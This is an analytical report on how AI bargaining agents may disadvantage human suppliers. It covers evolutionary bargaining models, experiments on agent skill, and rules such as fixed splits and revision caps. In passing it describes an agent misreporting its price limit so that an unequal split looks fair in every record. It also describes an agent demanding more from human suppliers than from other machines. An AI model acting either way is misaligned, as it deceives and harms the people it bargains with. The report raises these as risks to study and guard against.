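# Fair-split rules, revision caps and accommodating AI agents as protection for human bargainers

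## How bargaining habits form, and the three rules proposed to protect people

An AI bargaining agent is a program that negotiates prices, wages or contract terms for a person or firm, called its principal. The other party, its counterpart, may be another program or a person. People and agents adapt their bargaining at different speeds, and research on how groups learn to divide things suggests that this difference alone can give one side a larger share, even when both sides are equally skilled and want the same things. Three design rules could protect people: building a fair split into the agent, capping how fast it revises its strategy, or making it deliberately accommodating. Each has drawbacks, and understanding them requires knowing how bargaining habits form.

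Suppose a large retailer uses a purchasing agent to buy from many small suppliers. Each contract makes the two parties together 100 units better off than they would be without it, and they bargain over how to split this surplus. If the talks fail, the retailer buys elsewhere and the supplier looks for another customer. Payoffs are measured relative to these fallbacks, so both sides get zero if they don't reach a deal.

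### The Nash demand game

The simplest model of this contest is the Nash demand game, in which two parties each demand a share of a fixed sum. If the two demands fit within the sum, each party gets what it asked for. If they exceed it, each gets its fallback. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) uses a small version with 10 units on offer and three possible demands: Low (4), Medium (5) and High (6). Each unit stands for ten of the retailer's. The table gives the payoffs, with the retailer's first.

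| | Supplier demands 4 | Supplier demands 5 | Supplier demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retailer's agent demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Retailer's agent demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Retailer's agent demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When both sides demand 5, a supplier who drops to 4 loses a unit, and one who raises the demand to 6 pushes the total to 11 and gets nothing. The same holds for the retailer's agent, so neither side has a reason to move. The outcome is also stable when the agent demands 6 and the supplier 4. The agent already has the most it can get, and the supplier would get nothing by demanding 5 or 6, because the total would exceed 10. The same reasoning applies when the supplier demands 6 and the agent 4. Every other combination is unstable, because the demands either add up to more than 10 or leave something unclaimed that one party could get by asking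 for more.

So there are three resting points, and nothing in the table favors one over the others. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this difficulty decades earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considers a range of outcomes that are all better for both parties than no deal. At any point in that range, at least one party would have accepted less, and the other knows it, so logic alone cannot determine where they stop. In a market where the same kinds of parties meet repeatedly, the outcome depends on history. If suppliers have come to expect retailers to demand 6, each supplier does best to ask for 4, and when suppliers ask for 4, each retailer does best to demand 6.

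A pattern of this kind is a bargaining convention. The two groups make compatible demands, and no member gains by being the only one to change their demand. All the suppliers together might do better by refusing 4, but the first one to refuse loses the contract.

### Best reply and imitation

How does a market get to one convention and not another? Modellers mostly assume that people adapt in one of two ways.

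One is best reply, in which each party makes the demand with the highest payoff against what the other side is currently doing. In the simulations in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2017), each simulated person remembers the last few demands met from the other group (between 2 and 20, depending on the run), treats them as a fair sample, and picks the demand with the highest average payoff against them. A supplier who demands 4 always gets 4. A demand of 5 succeeds only when the buyer asks for 5 or less, so it beats 4 on average only if more than 80% of buyers do. A demand of 6 succeeds only against buyers who ask for 4, so it beats 4 only if they make up more than two thirds of buyers. A supplier who remembers ten buyers, three of whom demanded 6 and seven 5, will therefore ask for 4, even though most of those buyers would have accepted an equal split.

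The other is imitation. People copy members of their own group who are doing well, so demands that earn more than the group's average become more common and the rest die out. In Bruner's formula, the share of the group making a demand is multiplied each round by that demand's payoff and divided by the group's average payoff. Suppose suppliers are split equally among the three demands, and so are buyers. Among the suppliers, a demand of 4 earns 4 on average, a demand of 5 earns 3.33, and a demand of 6 earns 2. After one round of copying, 43% of suppliers ask for 4, 36% for 5 and 21% for 6. Imitation moves suppliers gradually toward 4, whereas suppliers who calculated their best reply would have switched to it immediately.

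Small differences between two groups can grow. In Bruner's example, 60% of one group, the Blues, demand 6 and the rest demand 4, while only 30% of the Greens demand 6. A Blue who demands 6 meets a Green asking for 4 seven times in ten and so averages 4.2, slightly more than the 4 guaranteed by asking for 4. A Green who demands 6 averages only 2.4. Blues therefore shift towards demanding 6 and Greens towards 4, which further raises the average for Blues who demand 6. This happens without anyone planning it, and the Blues' only advantage is the mix of demands they happened to start with.

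When the members of a single population bargain only with each other, they can get stuck in a mixture of people who demand 4 and people who demand 6. This wastes value, because two people who demand 4 leave 2 units unclaimed and two who demand 6 get no deal. The waste disappears when bargaining takes place between groups that can tell each other apart, such as buyers and suppliers, but the result may be a lasting inequality between them.

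### Why the slower side can end up with more

In some bargains, the party that cannot adjust may do better than the party that can. O'Connor introduces this surprising possibility with a story from Schelling, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. One driver tears out the steering wheel and throws it from the window in plain view. The other driver, who can still turn, must now swerve to avoid a crash.

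Schelling's essay describes a paradox, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, the seller can only accept that price or lose the sale. This works only if the seller can see the commitment, and if the seller has meanwhile made a rival commitment, there is no sale.

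Biologists arrived at a similar idea by studying evolution, where nobody makes commitments. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied how species that benefit each other come to divide the benefits. They found that the slowly evolving species is likely to get the larger share, and called this the Red King effect. Biologists had usually thought that fast adaptation was an advantage, since a predator that evolves too slowly falls behind its prey. They call that advantage the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is.

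Their model has the same structure as the demand game. Members of each species are either generous or selfish. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012) reuse the model's payoffs in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*. Two generous partners get 1.5 each, a selfish partner gets 2 from a generous one who gets 1, and two selfish partners get nothing. The species evolve toward one of two stable states, in which one species is selfish and the other generous. When both evolve equally fast, half of the possible starting mixtures lead to each state. When one evolves eight times as fast as the other, most lead to the fast species being generous and the slow one selfish.

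Bergstrom explained the mechanism with ants and caterpillars in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002). Some ants guard caterpillars against parasites and feed on a sugary liquid that the caterpillars produce. Whenever some ants evolve to leave for better food, caterpillars that offer more do better. If the ants stay, they eventually evolve to accept less. The rate of evolution determines how long a population can keep taking a poor offer before it gives way. In a companion chapter from the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied, which links their argument to Schelling's. The two differ in a way that matters for software, because Schelling's buyer has to make the commitment visible, while in the evolutionary model the other side only needs to react to the demands it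 meets.

The retailer's market can be run the same way. A third of each side again starts with each demand, but this time the buyers' demands stay fixed for ten rounds while the suppliers imitate one another. By Bruner's formula, 86% of suppliers then ask for 4, nearly all the rest for 5, and almost nobody for 6. When the buyers begin to adapt, demanding 6 earns them 5.2 on average, against 5.0 for an equal split. They drift towards 6, which gives the suppliers still more reason to stay at 4. Although the suppliers chose sensibly at every step, adapting first left them with less than an equal split.

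Among people, groups may learn at different speeds because they differ in size. If pairings are random, members of a small group often deal with members of the large group, who seldom meet them. The minority therefore has more to gain from learning how to deal with the majority, and adjusts faster. Bruner simulated this with the 4, 5 and 6 demands. When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60% of runs ended in the equal split, and the rest divided evenly between the two unequal conventions. When one group made up 1% of the population, about 62% of runs ended with the minority asking for 4 and the majority for 6, and fewer than 7% ended with those demands reversed. Both groups had the same preferences and abilities, and neither was prejudiced.

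The effect depends on how people learn. It does not arise under the simplest form of best reply, in which people switch to the better demand at a rate unrelated to how much they would gain, because both groups then adapt equally fast. O'Connor's simulated people also use best reply, but they reply to a memory, and minority members update their memories of the other group more often. The effect returned in these simulations and was sometimes stronger. In populations of 20 with demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the larger group was nearly certain to end up with the larger share at some majority sizes.

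It grew stronger still when some people began with old habits, with majority members opening with high demands and minority members with low ones. Risk aversion had a similar effect, since people who fear getting nothing tend to make the safe low demand. O'Connor points to survey evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk averse, and many small suppliers are presumably in that position when they bargain with a large retailer.

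These results all come from models. Bruner argues that group size alone could disadvantage minorities, not that it explains most of the disadvantage they face in reality. Bergstrom called the original result one building block that needed a lot more examination.

Slowness is also not always an advantage. Gokhale and Traulsen found that the faster species did better when each interaction involved twenty individuals instead of two. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, found that either species can have the advantage, depending on the payoffs and on whether the outcome is measured in the short run or the long run. A rule that works by changing an agent's speed could therefore help or hurt the people it is meant to protect.

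### What is different about deployed agents

A firm chooses how often it updates its agent, whereas the ants did not choose how fast they evolve and Bruner's minorities did not choose how often they meet the majority. Suppliers change their demands one by one, as each learns from its own contracts or hears how a neighbour fared. The retailer can change the demand in ten thousand negotiations with one software release, or it can leave the agent alone for a year. The side that deploys the agent can therefore decide whether it is the fastest party in the market to adapt or the slowest.

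Copies of an agent can also share a record of past deals. A supplier who signs three contracts a year has three observations, while the retailer's agent can draw on every contract the retailer ever signed. The economist Peyton Young showed, in a model that O'Connor discusses, that a long shared record tends to make a group steadier, because a few odd demands no longer change its best reply. Schelling noticed that dealing with many parties also makes a refusal more credible. A union that deals with many employers can refuse a concession on the ground that all the others would want it too, but an employer with a single plant cannot. The retailer can make the union's argument to its suppliers.

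In a hybrid population, where people and AI agents bargain with one another, an agent that can tell humans from machines can make a different demand of each. Bruner's simulated people do this with insiders and outsiders, choosing one of three demands for each group, which gives nine possible strategies. A purchasing agent could split equally with other firms' agents and demand 60 of the 100 units from every human supplier. If most of its contracts were with machines, its average share would look close to fair.

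### The three rules and their four costs

A fixed-split rule is built into an agent and sets the division it proposes and accepts, regardless of what it learns. A revision cap limits how often or how far a deployed agent may change its bargaining strategy. An accommodating agent is designed to concede more to a human counterpart than its principal's interest requires.

These rules act on different parts of the process. If the retailer's agent always demands 50 from everyone, a supplier's best reply is to demand 50 too, and once suppliers have learned this, nothing sustains the unequal conventions. The fixed-split rule applies Schelling's idea of commitment to a fair purpose. One way he lists to make a commitment stick is to send a bargaining agent with visible instructions that are hard to change. The same method would work for a retailer that demanded 60, so the number matters as much as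 the commitment. In the Nautilus interview *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor makes the general case for this type of remedy, arguing that explicit social rules are one of the best ways to deal with a particular inequity.

A revision cap leaves all three conventions possible and changes only how fast the agent moves between them. It makes the agent slower than it was and may make it the slower party, which is the side that tends to win where the Red King effect holds. An accommodating agent changes its demands, settling for 50 or 40 where it could have held out for 60, and once people know this, their best reply changes too.

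The most immediate drawback is lost deals. If an agent must demand 50 out of a surplus of 100 and the supplier insists on 60, their demands total 110 and they can't agree. Both sides get zero, and the supplier whom the rule was meant to protect goes without a contract. The same thing happens in Schelling's analysis when both sides commit to incompatible demands.

Exploitation is the danger that people learn how an agent yields and take more than its designer meant to give. An agent that accepts 40 from human counterparts will accept it from the sales director of a rich manufacturer as well as from a struggling workshop. In each such contract, the retailer gets 10 units less than it would from an equal split.

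That gap also creates competitive pressure. If a rival's unrestricted agent gets 60 units per contract and the rule-bound agent gets 50, the rival is ahead by 10,000 units after a thousand contracts. The retailer then has a reason to drop the rule, and the developer has a reason to sell an agent without it.

A rule may also be unenforceable because outsiders can't tell whether the agent follows it. To check for an equal split, an inspector has to know the size of the surplus, which depends on both parties' fallbacks, and bargainers have an incentive to misstate those. To check a revision cap, the inspector can examine the software but has to decide what counts as a change of strategy. For example, an agent with unchanged code might demand 50 on Monday and 60 on Tuesday after reading new sales figures.

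## Finding out what puts people at a disadvantage against AI bargainers

Suppose a supplier repeatedly gets 40 of the 100 units when it bargains with the retailer's agent. The supplier may be a poor negotiator. It may not know how much the retailer would be willing to pay, or it may always respond to the agent's opening offer instead of making its own. It may have no other customer. Or suppliers as a group may have settled into asking for 40 because they and the retailers adapted to each other at different speeds. The contract looks the same in all five cases, but none of the three rules would fix all of them, so a designer or regulator has to find the cause before choosing a rule.

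The way to tell the causes apart is to change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause | Rule that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Have a stronger negotiator, human or AI, bargain for the supplier | The supplier's share rises | Fixed split or accommodating agent |
| Information | Tell each side the other's true costs and values | The gap shrinks | Accommodating agent; fixed split only if someone can check the surplus |
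| First offer | Draw lots for who opens | Whoever opens gets more | Fixed split |
| Fallbacks | Compare suppliers who have another buyer with similar ones who don't | Suppliers with another buyer get more | Accommodating agent; fixed split in part |
| Speed of adaptation | Let the agent revise its demands weekly with some suppliers and yearly with others | The two groups of suppliers drift apart over time | Fixed split; revision cap if the agent gains by moving fast |

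Several causes can operate at once, and the research covers some of them much better than others.

### What agents have taken from people

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and machines play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for the other colors, between 10 cents and $1. Someone who values blue chips at 20 cents can gain by selling them to someone who values them at 90 cents. Each player proposes three trades, which the other two can accept or refuse.

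The researchers recruited 216 people, then replayed the same starting positions with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent tracks how much the other players might value their chips, eliminates the values that each acceptance or refusal rules out, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table shows the share of the largest possible total gain that each type of group achieved. The last column gives the proposer's average gain from an accepted trade in the three-color game.

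| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors | Proposer's gain per accepted trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 |

GPT-4o did about as well as people. It proposed trades that gave much of the gain to the other player, and other copies of it usually accepted. People asked for more and were refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and had the most proposals refused, but they still did best.

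An agent like that might do well against a small supplier, but this experiment can't show it, because every group contained only one type of player and so no person bargained with a machine. The scores measure how much value each type creates when bargaining with its own type, not how much it takes from another.

People and agents did play together in a later experiment with the same game. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people access to an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that could trade on their behalf. Groups made up only of copies of the agent achieved about 60% of the possible gain, compared with 54% for groups of people. Groups of people with access to the agent gained more than all-human groups, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of AI help. About half of the benefit went to people who weren't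 using the agent, because they received better offers from those who were.

So an agent that bargains better than people do can leave them better off, at least where there are good trades nobody has spotted. The retailer and its supplier have less room for this. If they are dividing a fixed 100 units, whatever the agent gains comes from the supplier.

Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a bot* (2026) is closer to that situation, though with the roles reversed. People played retailers who had to agree on a wholesale price and quantity with a supplier played by a language model. According to Fu, Hanaki and Wang's *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), most conditions produced outcomes much like those between two people. The model got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange structured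 offers but not talk.

If the model were just a better negotiator, its advantage should have appeared more widely. The pattern suggests that the terms of the bargaining mattered, and that letting people talk or sharing the inventory risk might have protected them without any of the three rules. Those two changes are still worth testing separately, since the effect appeared when people could not talk and the risk was not shared.

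### How much skill is worth

In Anthropic's experiment on skill, *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents did all the bargaining. The AI company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack without checking back with that person.

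Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees carried out the deals from only one run, an all-Opus one, by bringing in their belongings and exchanging them. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

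Because models were assigned at random, the researchers could compare the same person, and often the same object, with a stronger agent (Opus) and a weaker one (Haiku). People completed about two more deals with Opus. Among the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

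Across all 782 deals in the four runs, an Opus seller raised an item's price by $2.68, and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45. These estimates imply that a Haiku buyer facing an Opus seller would pay about $5 more than an Opus buyer facing a Haiku seller, in a market where the average price was $20. Some of this difference may come from finding better deals rather than bargaining harder, since the agents chose which offers to pursue.

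Other experiments between AI agents support the same conclusion. *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025) found that more capable agents earned more as sellers and saved more as buyers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents.

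A ranking of models by capability does not reliably predict who will lose, though. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. Within one company's range, the stronger model did do better. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the buyer cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

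Capability mattered more for outright mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. A supplier with a weak agent could avoid this kind of loss with a simple check that refuses any unprofitable contract, whatever rule the retailer's agent follows.

Differences in agents' instructions can also look like differences in skill. Some of the Project Deal employees had asked for tough bargaining. One wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another was anxious to seem nice to colleagues. The tough instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for this, the difference fell to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid no less than other buyers.

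That result may not hold in other markets. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Someone who replaces the retailer's agent to test for skill should therefore give the replacement the same instructions, because a difference in instructions might otherwise be mistaken for a difference in skill.

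### Why complaints are a poor signal

The Project Deal employees mostly didn't notice when they had a weaker agent. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where a score near either end meant the deal was unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle.

This average could hide strong complaints in opposite directions, but the other survey answers were similar. People were slightly more satisfied with deals that Opus had made for them, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, that split could also be chance.

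These employees could see the results of all four runs side by side, which no real supplier can do. A supplier who signs at 40 knows the price but can't know what a better negotiator would have got from the same agent that day. The stakes in the experiment were low, and a workshop that depends on the retailer for most of its income would watch its prices more carefully than someone selling an old bike, but it would still see only one outcome.

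People's satisfaction can also depend on how an agent behaves. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, studied human suppliers negotiating with a buyer's chatbot. A competitive chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms for the buyer, but suppliers trusted a collaborative one more and were more satisfied with it. Here the suppliers' feelings did match their results, but they may have been reacting to the chatbot's manner. If so, they might have complained little about a friendly chatbot that took as much as the competitive one.

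In the chip-trading experiment too, people did not prefer the kind of AI help that gained them the most. Zhu and colleagues offered people an AI advisor that recommended moves, a coach that commented on their plans, and a delegate that acted for them. People liked the advisor best but made the largest gains with the delegate.

A regulator that waits for complaints could therefore miss a large and lasting loss. It would learn more by having different negotiators bargain with the retailer's agent over identical contracts and comparing the prices. The retailer could run the same test before releasing a new version of the agent.

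### Information, first offers and fallbacks

A skilled negotiator can still do badly if the other side knows more. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain in a supply chain and varied what the buyer knew about the supplier's costs, which could be public, private, vague or deliberately misstated. Misstating them shifted profit to the supplier.

A fixed split gives little protection against an agent that misreports its limit. Suppose the lowest price a supplier could accept is 200 and the highest the retailer would pay is 300, a surplus of 100. If both report these limits honestly, an equal split sets the price at 250 and gives each side 50. If the retailer's agent instead reports a limit of 280, the surplus appears to be 80 and the equal split sets the price at 240. The supplier then gets 40 and the retailer 60. The rule was supposed to prevent this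 outcome, yet every record would show a fair split. When people are at a disadvantage because they lack information, somebody has to check the reported limits before the surplus is split. An accommodating agent could offset the supplier's loss without an agreed figure for the surplus, if it concedes enough.

The advantage of making the first offer is easier to test, because a coin toss can decide who opens. People seem to face a particular risk against AI, since Fu and colleagues found that going first was a bigger advantage in bargaining between a person and an AI than between two people. It mattered much less in Liang and Xu's negotiations between AI agents, where who opened, the models' capability and the buyer's private information together accounted for only 10% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced.

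The amount of the opening offer matters as well as its timing. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues report that the language models they tested tended to anchor at the extremes of the range of possible deals, while people adjusted more smoothly to the situation. If the retailer's agent opens by demanding 90, a supplier who talks it down to 60 may feel that the negotiation went well. A fixed-split agent would propose 50 whoever went first. Alternating who opens would be a milder remedy, since both sides could still bargain after the opening offer.

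The models that Shah and colleagues tested also held to their targets regardless of which side had more leverage. Such an agent wouldn't necessarily demand more from a supplier with no other buyer, but that supplier would be more likely to give in because it would lose more if the deal failed. A regulator could gauge this effect by finding a town where a second large buyer has opened and checking whether local suppliers start getting better terms from the retailer than similar suppliers elsewhere.

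If they do, a fixed split would help only partly. It stops the agent from claiming more than half the surplus, but a supplier that loses its other customer will accept a lower price than before, so an equal split of the new surplus will give it a lower price. An accommodating agent could make up some of the difference by conceding more to suppliers in weak positions.

Being unable to wait is a similar weakness. A supplier who has to pay wages on Friday can't hold out until the following week, while the retailer usually can. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience assigned to each agent explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced, far more than any property of the models. Both sides knew each other's assigned patience. Outside the laboratory, a firm can instruct its agent to bargain as if delay cost it almost nothing, even if that isn't true. An investigator who finds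 that suppliers do badly whenever time is short should look at those instructions as well as the suppliers' finances.

### Testing for speed of adaptation

None of the studies cited here reports varying how fast either side adapts. Qian and colleagues had people play two games each and found no significant improvement from the first to the second. Anthropic ran its four markets at the same time, so people had no chance to change their approach between them. Experiments like these can reveal differences in skill, but they are too short for the slow change in a whole group's expectations that produces the Red King effect. The claim that speed of adaptation puts people at a disadvantage against AI agents still rests on the models of learning and evolution described earlier.

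The retailer could test this directly by using the same model everywhere but letting the agent revise its demands every week in some regions and once a year in others. It would need to assign whole regions to one schedule or the other, because suppliers in the same area talk to each other, and a price learned from one version of the agent would affect how they bargained with the other. It would also have to keep the same model throughout the test, since an upgrade might make the agent more skilled as well as change its demands.

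Suppliers new to the market would help show whether a learned convention is the cause. If they get only 40 from their first contracts, it probably isn't. If they begin by asking for 50, lose several contracts and gradually come down to 40, they are learning what everyone else in the market already expects.

The order in which demands changed would then help to show whether a revision cap is worth trying. If the agent raised its demand from 50 to 60 soon after noticing that a few suppliers would accept less, and the others gave in afterwards, the retailer gained by moving quickly. A cap might then have given suppliers time to resist. But if suppliers lowered their demands while the agent's stayed the same, the agent was already the slower side, and capping its revisions would help to preserve the convention that was costing the suppliers money.

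## Deciding what counts as a fair split

So far the fair split has been 50 units out of 100, which works because all 100 units were surplus, with both parties' fallbacks already subtracted. Real contracts don't state the surplus, so the designer of a fixed-split rule has to decide what the parties are dividing as well as how to divide it. The designer must separately decide how the agent should answer a supplier who asks for more.

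### Dividing the total or dividing the surplus

Suppose a contract between a supplier and a retailer is worth 100 units in total. Without it, the supplier could earn 10 by using its machines for someone else, and the retailer could earn 60 by buying from a competitor. That adds up to 70, so the surplus from the contract is only 30.

The simplest rule divides the total T equally, so each side gets T/2. The rule is easy to explain, and a party with good alternatives gets no more than a party without them. But here it would give the retailer 50, which is 10 less than it can get elsewhere. The retailer would refuse, the 30 units of surplus would be lost, and the supplier would be left with its fallback of 10.

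Under equal division of the surplus, each side gets its fallback plus half of what the deal adds. If the supplier's fallback is s, the retailer's is r and the total to be split is T, the supplier gets s + (T − s − r)/2. With s = 10, r = 60 and T = 100, the supplier gets 10 + 15 = 25 and the retailer gets 60 + 15 = 75. The deal goes ahead and both sides are 15 better off, but the retailer keeps its initial lead of 50 and ends up with three times as much as the supplier.

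Halving the total protects weak suppliers as long as neither side's fallback is more than half of it. If the retailer's fallback were 40 instead of 60, halving the total would give the supplier 50, while halving the surplus would give it 35. A designer could keep some of this protection by giving the supplier as close to half the total as the retailer will accept. In the original example, the supplier would get 40 and the retailer 60. But the retailer then gains nothing from the deal, and will refuse it if the designer has underestimated the retailer's fallback by even one unit. No rule, including a legal minimum share, can get this supplier more than 40 without losing the contract.

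### Three formulas from bargaining theory

Halving makes sense for money, which is worth as much to the side that receives it as to the side that gives it up. Contracts also cover delivery dates, payment terms and the risk of unsold stock, and an extra week to deliver may help the supplier far more than it hurts the retailer. Bargaining theorists therefore give each possible deal a utility for each side, a number that measures how much that side values the deal. They define fair splits by each side's gain in utility over its fallback.

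In the table, S is the supplier's gain and R is the retailer's. S-max and R-max are the most that each could gain without leaving the other worse off than its fallback.

| Solution | Formula | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Choose the deal with the largest S × R | The units used to measure each side's utility don't matter |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Choose the best deal for which S/S-max = R/R-max | Each side gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for |
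| Egalitarian | Choose the best deal for which S = R | When better deals become possible, neither side loses |

If both sides care only about money and value every unit equally, all three solutions halve the surplus. In the example above, a supplier who receives x gains x − 10 and the retailer gains 40 − x. The product of the gains is largest at x = 25, where each side gains 15 and the product is 225. Each side could gain at most 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives each 15.

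Hard bargaining between equals can lead to the same split, but some negotiations collapse first. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models two parties who each choose how tough to be. Toughness brings a larger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse and therefore a reason to soften, so the two end up equally tough and split the surplus equally. In the basic example, half of all negotiations break down, although other versions of the model bring that figure close to zero. An agent that proposed an equal split from the start could avoid some of these breakdowns.

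The three solutions can differ when the sides value deals differently. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, give an example with three possible contracts. One is worth 5 to the first party and 60 to the second, another 12 and 20, and the last 36 and 1. The Nash solution picks 5 and 60, because their product is 300, compared with 240 and 36 for the others. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks 12 and 20, which give each party a third of its best result. No contract gives equal gains, but an egalitarian rule that makes the smaller gain as large as possible would also pick 12 and 20. If the first party is the supplier, it gets more than twice as much under either of these rules as under the Nash solution.

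In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed conditions that any reasonable solution should meet, and only the product formula meets them all. There must be no other deal that both sides would prefer. The result must also stay the same if the names of two otherwise identical parties are swapped, if someone's utility is measured in different units, or if deals the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway are removed.

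The last condition is the most disputed. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with the condition that if new deals raise the most one side can get at every level of gain for the other, that side should not end up with less. Nash's formula can break this condition. Suppose the best balanced deal is worth 75 to each side, and each side's best possible deal is worth 100 to it and nothing to the other. A new delivery system then makes possible a deal worth 100 to the retailer and 70 to the supplier, along with compromises between that deal and the supplier's best one. The supplier could now get more than 75 with the retailer still at 75, but the Nash solution gives the retailer 100 and cuts the supplier's share from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 77.

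On the other hand, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rewards a party that limits what the other can hope for. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe an experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which ten pairs of students divided a dollar, and one student in each pair could not receive more than 60 cents. All ten pairs split it equally, as Nash's formula predicts. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the capped student 37.5 cents. A retailer could exploit that solution by adopting a policy of never paying any supplier more than 60 units of a 100-unit surplus, which would make 37.5 units the supplier's fair share.

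The egalitarian solution comes from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), which covers the broader family of rules that keep the two sides' gains in a fixed ratio. These rules require measuring both sides' gains on a common scale, and people bargaining over money seem to use one. In another part of Nydegger and Owen's experiment, ten pairs of students divided 60 poker chips worth one cent each to one student and two cents each to the other. Both Nash's formula and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would give each student 30 chips. Every pair instead agreed to give 40 chips to the student whose chips were worth one cent and 20 to the other, so each earned 40 cents.

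People can equalize money only if they know what the other side is getting. In an earlier experiment, Roth and Malouf had pairs divide lottery tickets, with a prize of $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67% of the tickets on average. When each player knew only their own prize, they split the tickets almost equally. The groups were small, with eleven and eight pairs, but the difference was large. A supplier that learns how much the retailer makes on its goods may reject a split it would otherwise have thought fair.

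A market will not necessarily settle on any of these solutions by itself, either. Naidu and colleagues modelled how conventions change when a few people depart from them. In a game where the parties must agree on exactly the same contract, random departures lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while departures made only in the hope of gaining lead to Nash's if the two groups are equal in size. If the groups are unequal, such departures favor the smaller one, because chance more easily produces enough of them among its members to shift the convention. Bruner's simulations found the opposite, a disadvantage for the minority. In a market with few retailers and many suppliers, the effect Naidu and colleagues describe would favor the retailers.

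### When one side is more cautious

Suppose the supplier and the retailer's agent bargain over a surplus of 100 units, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The supplier is a person whose utility is the square root of the money they receive, so they would accept a guaranteed 25 units in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. The agent values every unit equally.

If the supplier gets x, the product of the gains is √x × (100 − x). This product is largest when x is 33.3, so the Nash solution gives the supplier a third of the money. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires √x/10 to equal (100 − x)/100, which gives the supplier 38.2.

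At an equal split, one more unit would raise the retailer's gain by 2% but the supplier's utility by about 1%, so moving a unit to the retailer increases the product. Moving more units keeps increasing it until the supplier has 33.3, where one more unit would raise either side's utility by 1.5%.

Nash's formula gives the more risk-averse party less, which is reasonable as a prediction. Rasmusen reports the same result in models where the parties take turns making offers, and in the model of toughness. But a protective rule shouldn't penalize caution, and under Nash's formula a small supplier would get a lower price for being cautious.

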